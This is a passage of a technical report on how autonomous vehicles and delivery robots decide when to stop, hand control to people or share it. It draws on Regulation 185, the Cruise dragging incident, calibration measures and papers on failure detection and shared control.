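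The rules were not yet in force in late 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the draft, No. 185. The rules will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of those countries object. They cover cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Expert groups concluded that delivery robots may need their own category, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the grocery robot's designer probably cannot rely on the rules.

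Regulation 185 replaces the minimal risk condition with a "mitigated risk condition". It establishes when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or what the final state should be. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for a full stop with the parking brake on. Its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space.

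This flexibility suits vehicles as different as a bus and a small van, but it makes compliance harder to check. *ADS* (2026), a comment on the reporting rules by the engineering society SAE, points out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. The regulation also does not require a report when a vehicle reaches the mitigated condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur during that condition. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that all automated driving features, with or without a person to fall back on, aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

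Negotiators were still working on the details in September 2026, when a British paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs set out open questions about the definition of the condition, the risk assessment and a vehicle's duties after it stops. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed an explicit rule that the system must cancel the handback and bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition if the user is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out. They also proposed that the system skip the handback if there is too little time for it. Regulation 157 already has a comparable sequence for a driver who does not respond.

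### The Cruise collision: a second manoeuvre after a stop

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but ran into her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to about 7 miles per hour (11 km/h), before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

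Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi was programmed to get out of traffic after a side impact. The software had also lost track of the woman, although a side camera still showed her legs. Cruise described the same fault in its recall notice to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. After some collisions, the notice said, the car could try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software.

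In the earlier estimate's terms, the design treated *m*, the risk of the manoeuvre itself, as small. That is reasonable for a scraped door, and *rt*, the risk of standing in a traffic lane, then determines whether the car should pull over. With a person under the car, however, the manoeuvre was almost certain to cause harm. Pulling over also required much more information about what was around and under the car than staying put did, and the software was least likely to have that information just after a collision. A graded design could have held the taxi at its first stop until a remote operator had looked at the camera images and approved a move, though it would have blocked a lane for longer after minor collisions.

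On 24 October 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the department, Cruise had first shown it video only up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had meant to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that connection problems had probably interfered with the video at some meetings. The state's Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers in driverless cars, and the company soon paused its driverless fleet nationwide.

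The later penalties concerned disclosure. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

### What a precise definition would need

In his Stanford Center for Internet and Society commentary on attainable and expected conditions, Bryant Walker Smith objects that J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the system's own failures. Suppose a manufacturer installs no adequate backup power supply and the main supply fails. Under J3016, stopping in the lane can then count as the minimal risk condition, so the poor design lowers the standard the car must meet. Smith's expected condition keeps the standard the same, so the car has failed to meet it.

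Regulation 157 has the same weakness, since it lists system failures among the circumstances that determine the best achievable stop. The weakness matters less there than it would for a driverless vehicle, because a driver is in the seat to take over. Changing "minimal" to "mitigated" removes the implication that the risk could not be lower, but does not specify how low it must be.

Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, proposed a minimum requirement that the vehicle stop outside any active traffic lane unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. He also proposed a ranking of stopped states, from stopping in place, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. In the Cruise collision, where a person was under the taxi, the minimum requirement would send the taxi to the kerb if it had no exception. The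 exception would correctly keep the taxi in place only if a person under it counts as something in the environment that prevents the move, and only if the software detects her.

A definition that covers only the final state would also leave out what happened between the taxi's two stops. The definition therefore needs to specify where the machine should be, how it may get there, and how long it may stay. For the grocery robot, it could require the robot to be off the road with its brakes on, to leave room for pedestrians, and to have a crew on the way within 15 minutes. After any contact, the robot would have to stay still until a person had checked around and beneath it, even if that kept it in the road.

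## Measuring how far the system can be relied on

Under its mode table, the grocery robot slows down when its detection range shrinks and asks for help when it loses its position. Both rules depend on the robot detecting the problem in time. A confidence signal is any measurement that helps estimate how likely a system is to act correctly now. Each of the six main types misses some failures, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the signal.

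| Signal | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and link health | A dead scanner, a low battery, a dropped data link | Good data that the software misreads |
| Departure from the operating domain | Night, heavy rain, a street outside the map | Conditions that no sensor measures |
| The model's own stated probability | Close calls between possible answers | Confident mistakes |
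| Disagreement among several models | Situations that the training data did not settle | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Unfamiliar input | Scenes unlike the training data | Failures in familiar scenes |
| Past success in similar situations | Places and tasks where the system often fails | New situations, and differences the system does not record |

Health checks are the easiest to build, because a dead scanner or a dropped link stops sending data. In an early concept for a team of lunar exploration robots, *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, Roehr and Shi proposed a single self-confidence score that combined battery level, hardware and software checks, task progress and past experience. Their first experiments were simulations. A health check cannot detect software that misinterprets good data, as Cruise's software did after its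 collision.

In an example from *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a car's makers might at first allow it to drive itself only on highways, by day and in clear weather. The car can check those limits with a map, a clock and a rain sensor. But a robot's sensors may not detect black ice on a pavement or an obstacle in dense fog. Basich and colleagues also warn that early tests can make a system seem more competent than it is, and its designers may then let it operate in too wide a range of conditions.

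A classifier usually gives a probability with each answer. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) points out that many recent robot controllers produce movements without one. Developers of these controllers instead measure how much several outputs disagree. They can train several models separately and compare the outputs, but this takes a lot of computation for large models. They can also run one model several times, or make slightly altered copies of it. Models trained on the same data may still agree on the same wrong action.

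*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) adapts for robots a common detector of unfamiliar input that uses two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change. Developers train the second to reproduce the first one's outputs on data from successful runs. The two networks' outputs then differ more for new scenes than for familiar ones. However, a new scene may be harmless. For example, if a shop paints its door green, the pavement outside is no harder to follow.

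A record of past success is only as good as the number of cases behind it. Roehr and Shi's formula for how far an operator should trust a robot blends the success rate in the present conditions with a general one:

trust = *w* × (success rate in these conditions) + (1 − *w*) × (general success rate)

The weight *w* is the number of recorded attempts divided by the minimum number the designer requires, capped at 1. Suppose the grocery robot has succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts at one junction, its general success rate is 98 percent, and the designer requires 40 attempts. Then *w* is 0.25 and the estimate is 96 percent. If the robot keeps failing one time in ten, the estimate will fall to 90 percent by the fortieth attempt. The designer also has to decide which attempts count as similar, because an average that combines dry and icy crossings is not accurate for either.

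### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the decisions it makes with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average mismatch. The designer sorts past decisions into groups by stated confidence and calculates

ECE = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

where *N* is the total number of decisions, *n*ᵢ is the number in group *i*, *a*ᵢ is the share of that group that was right, and *c*ᵢ is the group's average stated confidence.

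Suppose the grocery robot judges 1,000 times whether a crossing is clear.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right | Mismatch | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 480 | 80% | 15 points | 0.090 |
| 75% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 5 points | 0.015 |
| 55% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 5 points | 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.11, or 11 percentage points, and most of it comes from the top row. The 600 decisions with a stated confidence of 95 percent should include 30 mistakes, but they include 120. The designer should check each row as well as the ECE, because the robot acts without help on its most confident decisions, and an average can hide a large error in them.

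A signal with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. The robot was right in 750 of the 1,000 cases. If it had stated 75 percent every time, its ECE would be zero, but the signal could not separate the safe crossings from the dangerous ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is a common measure of how well a signal separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The robot in the table scores only 0.59.

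The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The robot in the table scores 0.198, which is worse than the 0.188 it would get by always stating 75 percent. If the designer replaces each stated figure with the observed share (80 percent in place of 95, for example), the score improves to 0.183. This correction, called recalibration, does not change the ranking of the decisions, and it works only while conditions stay as they were when the designer collected the data.

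### How well language models are calibrated

Language models that carry out tasks on computers often overestimate their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three models each attempted tasks that could take 15 minutes. The models then reviewed the finished attempts without seeing the test results and estimated the probability of success.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
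|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models were 5.5 times as likely to confidently predict success for a failed task as to doubt a successful one. Their estimates for successful and failed tasks overlapped almost completely, so recalibration alone would not have helped much. An adversarial version of the review gave the best calibration for all three models.

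*Blind Spots* (2026) reports a similar bias in newer models that made their estimates before starting. On one set of tasks, the estimates exceeded actual success rates by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, all the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. The smaller models, which would need to pass tasks to a stronger model most often, were thus the worst at judging when to do so.

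Self-reported confidence may still help to rank cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found it useful for this, but concluded that it should not be read as a probability without recalibration. The paper attributes the bias partly to agents justifying an action they have already chosen. Developers can also train a model to give better estimates, for example by rewarding it for a low Brier score. However, according to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier training of this kind targeted single answers, not the eventual success of a long task.

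### Why confidence is not risk

Confidence is the probability of being right, whereas risk also depends on what happens if the system is wrong. The grocery robot may be 99.9 percent confident that a parked car is red, but its route does not depend on the colour. It may be only 60 percent confident that a dark shape behind the car is a shadow and not a child, in which case it should stop.

High confidence can also be too low for the task. A robot that crosses 30 roads a day and is correctly 99 percent sure each time that the road is clear will misjudge a crossing about every three days. Any threshold for changing mode must therefore reflect how serious a mistake would be. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, recommend stricter initial limits where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians, in poor visibility or at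 large junctions. They would allow a car more freedom on a highway if early tests showed a low risk there.

### Four triggers for a handback

Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues, in *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, compared four confidence measures that a robot could use to decide when to ask for help. A simulated four-legged robot had to find a tennis ball in a maze and avoid a trap. It learned by trial and error to estimate the value of each action in each of 480 combinations of position and heading, called states. The team stopped training early, so that about 8 percent of the robot's chosen actions were wrong, meaning they did not lead to the ball within 30 moves. Each measure triggered a handback in the 15 percent of states where it gave the lowest confidence. The team repeated the test in 200 mazes.

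| Measure | What it uses | Wrong actions that triggered a handback |
|---|---|---|
| Historical upper confidence bound | How far the current value estimate is from the upper end of its recent history | 82.7% |
| Choice difficulty | The gap in value between the best and second-best actions | 67.3% |
| Gaussian choice difficulty | The same gap, using the likely upper end of each value | 28.9% |
| Count of examples | How often the robot visited the state in training | Worst of the four overall |

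The best measure detects value estimates that are still changing. Choice difficulty worked poorly when two actions were about equally good and both led to the ball, a case where uncertainty about which to take carried no risk. Counting visits gave high confidence near the robot's starting point and low confidence far away, whether or not the robot's actions there were correct.

The best measure left 90.9 percent of correct actions uninterrupted. In 1,000 states, about 82 of the robot's actions would be wrong and 918 correct. Using this measure, the robot would ask for help with 68 of the wrong actions and 84 of the correct ones, so more than half of its requests would be unnecessary. Crockett and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 94.4 percent. They calculated it for correct actions, which are so common that a robot that never asked for help would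 score about 96 percent. The numbers of missed errors and needless requests are therefore more useful for judging the trigger.

Seven people then supervised the robot while playing a memory game on another screen. In two-minute rounds, the robot found an average of 24.0 balls when it asked for help and 19.3 when the person had to notice that it needed help. All seven said that watching for trouble took more mental effort. With so few participants and so simple a task, the trial only suggests that a robot with a reasonably good trigger for requesting help performs better than one that depends on a distracted supervisor to notice problems.

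### Learning competence from human responses

Basich and colleagues' competence-aware system learns how much authority a person will allow it in each situation. It has four levels, from lowest to highest: the person performs the action, the system acts only after asking for approval, the system acts under supervision, and the system acts alone. For each situation and action, it stores the permitted levels and estimates how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override. It then plans its actions and levels together to minimise a total penalty that includes the person's effort. It updates its estimates after each response, and must get permission before trying a level that is not yet permitted.

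The team simulated a delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a university campus. At first it needed a person's approval or manual control at every obstacle. The table shows how its actions were distributed when it repeated one task.

| Run | Robot acts alone | Person supervises | Person approves first | Person performs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 41.7% | none | 45.8% | 12.5% |
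| 25 | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 100 | 81.8% | none | none | 18.2% |
| 150 | 87.5% | none | none | 12.5% |

The intermediate levels helped the robot learn, but it ended up with a binary arrangement in which either the robot or the person handled each action. Basich and colleagues attribute this to the costs of human help in this example and do not expect it everywhere. The robot needed about 275 responses to choose the best level in nearly all the states it could still reach, and about 375 when it was given random tasks across the whole campus.

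In another simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving in the oncoming lane. The system was limited in how far it could generalise, so permission to edge out when an oncoming car was far away did not count as permission at any other distance. Even so, the car chose the best level in almost 90 percent of states after fewer than 60 responses.

"Best" here means the level with the lowest total penalty given how the simulated person responds, and is not based on accident records. A supervisor who approves too readily could teach the robot to take too much authority, and an overcautious one could teach it to take too little. The method also assumes that people respond consistently. If a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and cannot tell them apart, its supervisor's correct approvals and refusals will look random to it, and it may settle on asking for help at every door. Basich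 and colleagues' 2022 version detects such cases and splits the situation into finer ones, so that the responses become predictable again.

### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Newer work looks for signs during a task that a robot is about to fail. Much of it concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks from their training, but in only 30 to 60 percent of attempts at new ones.

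*SAFE* trains a small neural network on the model's internal activity during successful and failed runs. The network produces a failure score as each new run proceeds. The table gives the average AUROC in simulation for this detector and for good detectors based on other signals. "New tasks" were absent from the detectors' training data.

| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own stated probability | 0.56 | 0.62 |
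| Disagreement among 10 sampled movements | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Unfamiliar input | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Similarity to past successes and failures | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| *SAFE*'s learned detector | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The row for stated probability covers only two of the four test set-ups, because the other models do not produce such probabilities. Most of the detectors that learned from examples did worse on new tasks, where the unfamiliar-input detector no longer did better than disagreement. Sampling 10 movements slowed the robot models by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, while *SAFE*'s detector added less than a millisecond.

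Römer and colleagues built a failure detector that does not need examples of failure. It raises an alarm only if recent camera images are unfamiliar and the robot's planned movements are also uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how far sampled movements scatter, without counting a clear choice between, say, passing an obstacle on the left or on the right as uncertainty. Over five simulated and real tasks, this rule caught 91 percent of failures but also raised alarms in 35 percent of successful runs. With the same thresholds, raising an alarm on either signal alone caught every failure but also raised alarms in 95 percent of successful runs.

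Failures were common in these tests, and false alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 2 percent of the grocery robot's trips would fail. In 1,000 trips, a detector with the same detection and false-alarm rates as the two-signal rule would catch 18 of the 20 failures and raise 343 false alarms. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each one stopped the robot and called a crew, but might be acceptable if the robot only slowed to 2 km/h.

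No single signal predicts failure best under all unfamiliar conditions. Lee and Har compared the movements proposed by a robot model and four slightly altered copies of it, over 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, altered surroundings or changes to the objects' appearance. Disagreement among the copies had the highest average AUROC, 0.87, but fell to 0.64 in one group of tasks with moved objects. A detector of unfamiliar input averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. When Lee and Har trained a real robot arm to pick up a green cup and then gave it a black one, the detector did better, scoring 0.95 against 0.86 for disagreement, though this test had only 50 runs. They suggest that novelty may be a better sign of failure when a robot has only one task.

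Most of these detectors set their alarm threshold from a batch of successful runs, using a method called conformal prediction. This method can keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 5 percent of successful runs, but only if later runs resemble that batch. It does not limit how many failures the detectors miss.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when later runs are different, giving real robot arms new objects, cluttered tables, changed lighting and new tasks. For one robot model, *SAFE*'s detector had an F1 score of 0.41 for finding failures, whereas predicting failure every time scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. Adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54, still below the score for always predicting failure. For a second model,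 the same change raised the detector's score from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. The detector's scores are averages over nine alarm thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold might do better.

Rajaprakash and colleagues caution that their method may still fail in conditions unlike those in the added runs. The grocery robot's designer should therefore collect runs in rain, snow and crowds, and count missed failures and false alarms separately for each condition. She should also compare the detector with one that always raises an alarm and one that never does. If she has no runs from a snowy street market, she should exclude snowy street markets from the operating domain, even if the detector's score there looks normal.

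## Turning confidence into a level of authority

The grocery robot needs thresholds to decide from an estimate of risk whether to carry on, ask for help or stop. The designer can derive these thresholds by comparing the expected loss from each response.

### Thresholds from expected cost

Suppose the robot estimates the probability *p* that its next move would be an error, such as rolling into the path of a bicycle. In invented units, the loss is *L* = 1,000 for an error, *s* = 5 for a request to the operator (her time and the robot's wait), and *h* = 60 for holding position. The operator mistakenly approves a share *m* = 0.1 of the errors she reviews.

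| Response | Expected cost | With these figures |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | *pL* | 1,000*p* |
| Ask the operator | *s* + *mpL* | 5 + 100*p* |
| Hold position | *h* | 60 |

Acting alone and asking have the same expected loss when *pL* = *s* + *mpL*, so the lower threshold is *p* = *s*/(*L*(1 − *m*)). Asking and holding have the same expected loss when *s* + *mpL* = *h*, so the upper threshold is *p* = (*h* − *s*)/(*mL*).

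| Share of errors the operator misses | Act alone if *p* is | Ask if *p* is | Hold if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.0056 | 0.0056 to 0.55 | above 0.55 |
| 0.5 | below 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.11 | above 0.11 |
| 0.95 | below 0.06 | never | above 0.06 |

Asking a careful operator is worthwhile over a wide range of confidence levels. Even if the robot would be wrong half the time, asking her has an expected loss of 55, slightly less than holding, because she stops nine errors in ten. An operator who misses half the errors is worth asking only over a much narrower range, and one who misses nearly all of them is not worth asking.

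The formula assigns no loss to an error that the operator catches, but the robot may have to hold after she refuses. With that included, the expected loss from asking is *s* + *mpL* + (1 − *m*)*ph*. With *m* = 0.1, the upper threshold falls from 0.55 to 0.36, while the lower one hardly changes. Losses also vary with place. For example, *s* is higher for a request made in the middle of a road than for one made on the pavement, so the robot should act alone at higher values of *p* on the road.

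Minimising expected loss can still allow too many errors, because small risks add up over many crossings. If the total is unacceptable, the designer has set *L* too low or needs a separate limit on the number of errors.

These thresholds also treat each decision separately. *Variable autonomy assignment algorithms for human-robot interactions* (Robinson, 2021) applies expected cost to whole tasks. The method divides a task into steps that either a person or a machine can perform, estimates the cost and failure probability of each option, and works backwards from the goal to find the plan with the lowest expected cost. This matters when an early choice changes later costs. For example, if the grocery robot holds at one junction, it may reach the next during the school run.

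### When a supervised mode is worth having

The robot has a reason to ask only if the lower threshold is below the upper one:

*s*/(*L*(1 − *m*)) < (*h* − *s*)/(*mL*), which simplifies to *s* < *h*(1 − *m*)

Comparing the options at *p* = *h*/*L*, or 0.06 here, shows whether asking is ever the best choice. At that point, acting alone and holding both have an expected loss of *h*, while asking has an expected loss of *s* + *mh*. Unless asking has the lower loss there, it is not the best choice at any value of *p*. The difference, *h*(1 − *m*) − *s*, is also the most that one request can save. It is 49 units with the operator who misses a tenth of the errors and 25 with the one who misses half.

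Whether a supervised mode is worth having depends on the penalty for a request, the penalty for a hold and the operator's accuracy. A higher penalty for an error, *L*, lowers both thresholds but does not affect this condition. For a supervised mode to be worth having, the penalty for a request must be less than 54 units when *m* = 0.1 and less than 30 when *m* = 0.5.

Slow supervision raises *s*. If each minute of waiting adds 10 units, a five-minute wait raises *s* to 55, and even the careful operator is no longer worth asking. Timeouts also make asking less worthwhile. If a share *u* of requests go unanswered and end in a hold, the condition becomes *s* < *h*(1 − *m*)(1 − *u*), so the limit of 54 falls to 27 when half of the requests time out. A supervised mode that works well when an operator looks after one machine can therefore lose its benefit when the operator looks after several and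 requests have to queue.

Poor supervision raises *m*. Some errors can also have a much higher *m* than others, such as errors caused by dirt on a camera that the robot and the operator share. The designer should therefore measure *m* separately for each of the robot's reasons for asking. Where the condition fails, she should leave out the supervised mode and use the binary rule, under which the robot acts alone when *p* is below *h*/*L* and holds when *p* is above it.

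Even where the condition holds, the benefit of the mode may not justify building and testing it, depending on how many decisions fall between the thresholds. For example, a robot whose estimates are nearly all below 0.001 or above 0.6 would almost never ask.

The best order of responses can also differ from the grocery robot's. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence for software that runs operations such as supply chains. The system loses some of its permitted actions when a threshold is crossed, reverts to a conservative policy if trouble persists, and needs a person's authorisation if risk stays high. Putting the person last makes sense where a conservative policy sacrifices little and a reviewer's time is expensive. Dai and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds by weighing missed detections, false alarms, delays and reviewers' workload, and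 logging the reason for each change.

### What an underestimate costs

These thresholds work as intended only if the estimates are calibrated. The table shows what happens if the robot understates every error probability tenfold and the operator misses a tenth of the errors.

| True *p* | Stated *p* | What the robot does | Cost | Cheapest response | Its cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
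| 0.002 | 0.0002 | Acts alone | 2 | Act alone | 2 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | Acts alone | 20 | Ask | 7 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | Acts alone | 50 | Ask | 10 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | Asks | 25 | Ask | 25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | Asks | 85 | Hold | 60 | 25 |

The loss never exceeds 45 units per decision, because the robot starts asking once the true probability passes 0.056, and the operator then catches most of its errors. With the same tenfold mistake, a robot that can only act or hold keeps acting until the true probability reaches 0.6, where it loses 540 units per decision.

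This is a strong argument for graded authority, but it depends on how reliably the operator catches errors. If she misses half the errors, the graded robot can lose up to 445 units per decision, because it keeps asking her when it should hold. A designer who trusts neither the estimates nor the operator should therefore lower the threshold for holding.

Overstating the risk tenfold has a smaller effect on each decision but affects more of them. When the true probability is 0.001, the robot asks, at a loss of 5.1 units, instead of acting alone at a loss of 1. Most of its decisions are probably of this kind.

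### Flickering, hysteresis and dwell time

An estimate that hovers near a threshold can make a system change mode many times a minute. If the grocery robot's estimate wavers between 0.005 and 0.006, the operator will repeatedly confirm a return to full autonomy, and the robot will soon drop back each time. A machine that can raise its own authority would switch back and forth without involving her.

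Hysteresis prevents this by using a stricter threshold for regaining authority than for losing it. The robot could lose autonomy above 0.0056 and become eligible to regain it only below 0.003. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the normal scatter of the estimate. If readings vary by 0.001 either way in steady conditions, a gap of 0.0026 is just wide enough. Hysteresis also causes some unnecessary requests. At *p* = 0.004, a robot still in supervised control makes a request that costs 5.4 units, although acting alone would cost 4.

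Hysteresis does not help if the estimate repeatedly swings across the whole gap, as it might when groups of pedestrians pass. The designer can add a minimum dwell time, which is how long the system must stay in a mode before leaving it. This should apply only to regaining authority, because delaying a drop would leave the robot with authority it ought to have lost.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, derived a dwell time for a parcel robot on a pavement. A learned controller normally steers the robot, and a simple fallback controller takes over if the robot strays too far from its path. In simulations from the permitted starting states, the fallback needed at most 12.45 seconds to settle the robot back on the path, so the team made the fallback keep control for at least that long. They found that such a long period reduced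 the use of the learned controller and so slowed the robot.

Rapid switching can also make a machine unstable. Two controllers may each be able to bring a robot back to its path, yet alternating between them can make it swing more and more widely, because each may hand over in a state that is awkward for the other. To rule this out, engineers use a score that is zero on the path and larger for worse deviations, known as a Lyapunov function. Each controller can have its own score. Suppose the score in use always shrinks at a rate of at least λ per second, and changing from one controller's score to another's multiplies it by at most μ. After *N* switches in *t* seconds, the final score is at most

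μᴺ × e^(−λ*t*) × the starting score

If switches are on average τ seconds apart, *N* is about *t*/τ, and the score tends to zero provided that

τ > ln μ / λ

This is the average-dwell-time condition. With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, switches must be more than 2.8 seconds apart on average. A few can be closer together if longer gaps offset them, which a fixed minimum would not allow. Jäger and colleagues suggest using an average dwell time to return control sooner, but warn that this needs stricter monitoring.

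The condition assumes that every controller is stable by itself. Nobody has shown this for most learned controllers, so a designer cannot use the formula to justify switching freely between one of them and a verified fallback. But she can require proof of recovery before each return of control. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues do this for a later version of the parcel robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). They replace the fixed 12.45 seconds with a check that the robot's position and heading are close enough to the path. To provide hysteresis, they make the region for returning control smaller than the one in which they have proved that the fallback converges.

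### Sharing control continuously

Instead of switching between a person and a machine, a system can mix their commands:

command = *a* × human + (1 − *a*) × machine

The person's share, *a*, lies between 0 and 1 and usually falls as the machine's confidence rises. The grocery robot's remote operator never steers, but a crew member who walks beside it with a joystick could. If *a* is 0.25 and she steers 10 degrees left while the machine steers 2 degrees right, the robot turns 1 degree left.

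*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) shows that many earlier methods for helping people steer robots fit this formula. An outright switch is the special case in which *a* is always 0 or 1. In their system, a robot arm predicts which object the person wants to grasp. One of the confidence measures they propose is max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*), where *d* is the distance to the predicted object and *D* is the distance at which confidence reaches zero.

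Dragan and Srinivasa call help timid if the machine takes a small share of control even when confident, and aggressive if it takes a large share even when unsure. In a study with eight people, participants preferred aggressive help on hard tasks but were split on easier ones. The follow-up paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), recommends that each side's share also depend on the robot's confidence in the user. Northwestern University's *Dynamic Allocation of Autonomy* reports that a machine is less accurate at guessing what a person wants when the person's commands arrive over a more limited channel.

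Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, tested continuous sharing on a robot arm that had to put a peg into a hole. The arm followed a fixed path to the expected position of the hole and could not correct it. An operator watched through a camera and guided the peg with a hand controller. In the notation used here, her share was

*a* = ½ × [1 − erf(*d*/(σ√2))]

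where *d* is the height of the peg above the expected position, σ is the standard deviation of the position error (10 mm) and erf is the error function from the normal distribution. She had about 2 percent of the command at 20 mm, 16 percent at 10 mm and half at the expected surface.

This rule gives the person more control near the goal, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's distance measure gives her less. Their robot's estimate of which object the person wants becomes more certain as the robot approaches. The target of Owan's robot is known from the start, but the robot is most likely to fail at the hole, which might be out of place. A designer therefore has to decide what the machine's confidence should measure before using it to set *a*.

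The operator could also feel the machine's confidence through the hand controller, which pulled her towards the planned path with a stiffness of up to 75 newtons per metre. The stiffness fell towards 10 as the machine's share of control decreased. Near the hole, the shares fluctuated rapidly when her command differed greatly from the machine's. A filter that smoothed changes over about 0.08 seconds stopped this.

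Owan and colleagues ran 70 trials with automation alone and 70 with shared control, moving the hole sideways by up to 30 mm. Automation alone failed more often than it succeeded once the hole was more than 6 mm out of place. With shared control, every trial succeeded, but the average time rose from 4.52 to 5.79 seconds. All the shared trials used one practised operator, and the experiment did not compare them with her working alone or with a switch that gave her full control near the hole. It therefore shows that a person who can see the hole helps a machine that cannot, but not that blending control is better than switching it.

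Designers should also be wary of the paper's rule for several independent causes of failure, which sets the machine's share of command to one minus the product of their probabilities. Two causes with a 10 percent chance each would give the machine a 99 percent share, although the chance that neither occurs is only 81 percent. A third such cause would raise the share to 99.9 percent, when it ought to fall.

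Blending also carries errors in the machine's confidence over into its authority, so a machine with high confidence in the wrong goal can override a person who is right. In an experiment in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), monkeys steered a robot toward a target through an implanted brain–machine interface, and an obstacle appeared on the way. They reached the target in 79.4 percent of trials with shared control and 57.1 percent with direct control. In one of the failures, the software assigned high confidence to the wrong target and overrode the monkey's late correction.

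### When two safe commands average into a collision

Suppose the crew member and the grocery robot both see a bollard ahead. The robot's centre must pass at least 0.6 metres from the bollard's centre to avoid hitting it. She aims 1 metre to the left of the bollard and the robot aims 1 metre to the right, so both paths are safe. Blending the two gives a path 1 − 2*a* metres to the right. With *a* = 0.5, the robot drives straight at the bollard, and it hits it for any value of *a* between 0.2 and 0.8.

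*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes this failure and proves that linear blending is generally not the best choice when either party has several good options. Adjusting the shares does not solve the problem, because the machine overrides the person's safe choice when it has most of the control and gives her little help when she does. Changing *a* gradually is no safer, because moving from 0.1 to 0.9 passes through all the values that cause a collision.

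Trautman's remedy is to have the machine keep track of several possible paths. If it has also planned a slightly slower path to the left of the bollard, it can combine that path with the crew member's command. The paper derives this method from probability theory but includes no experiments. The method also requires the machine to find the alternative paths in time.

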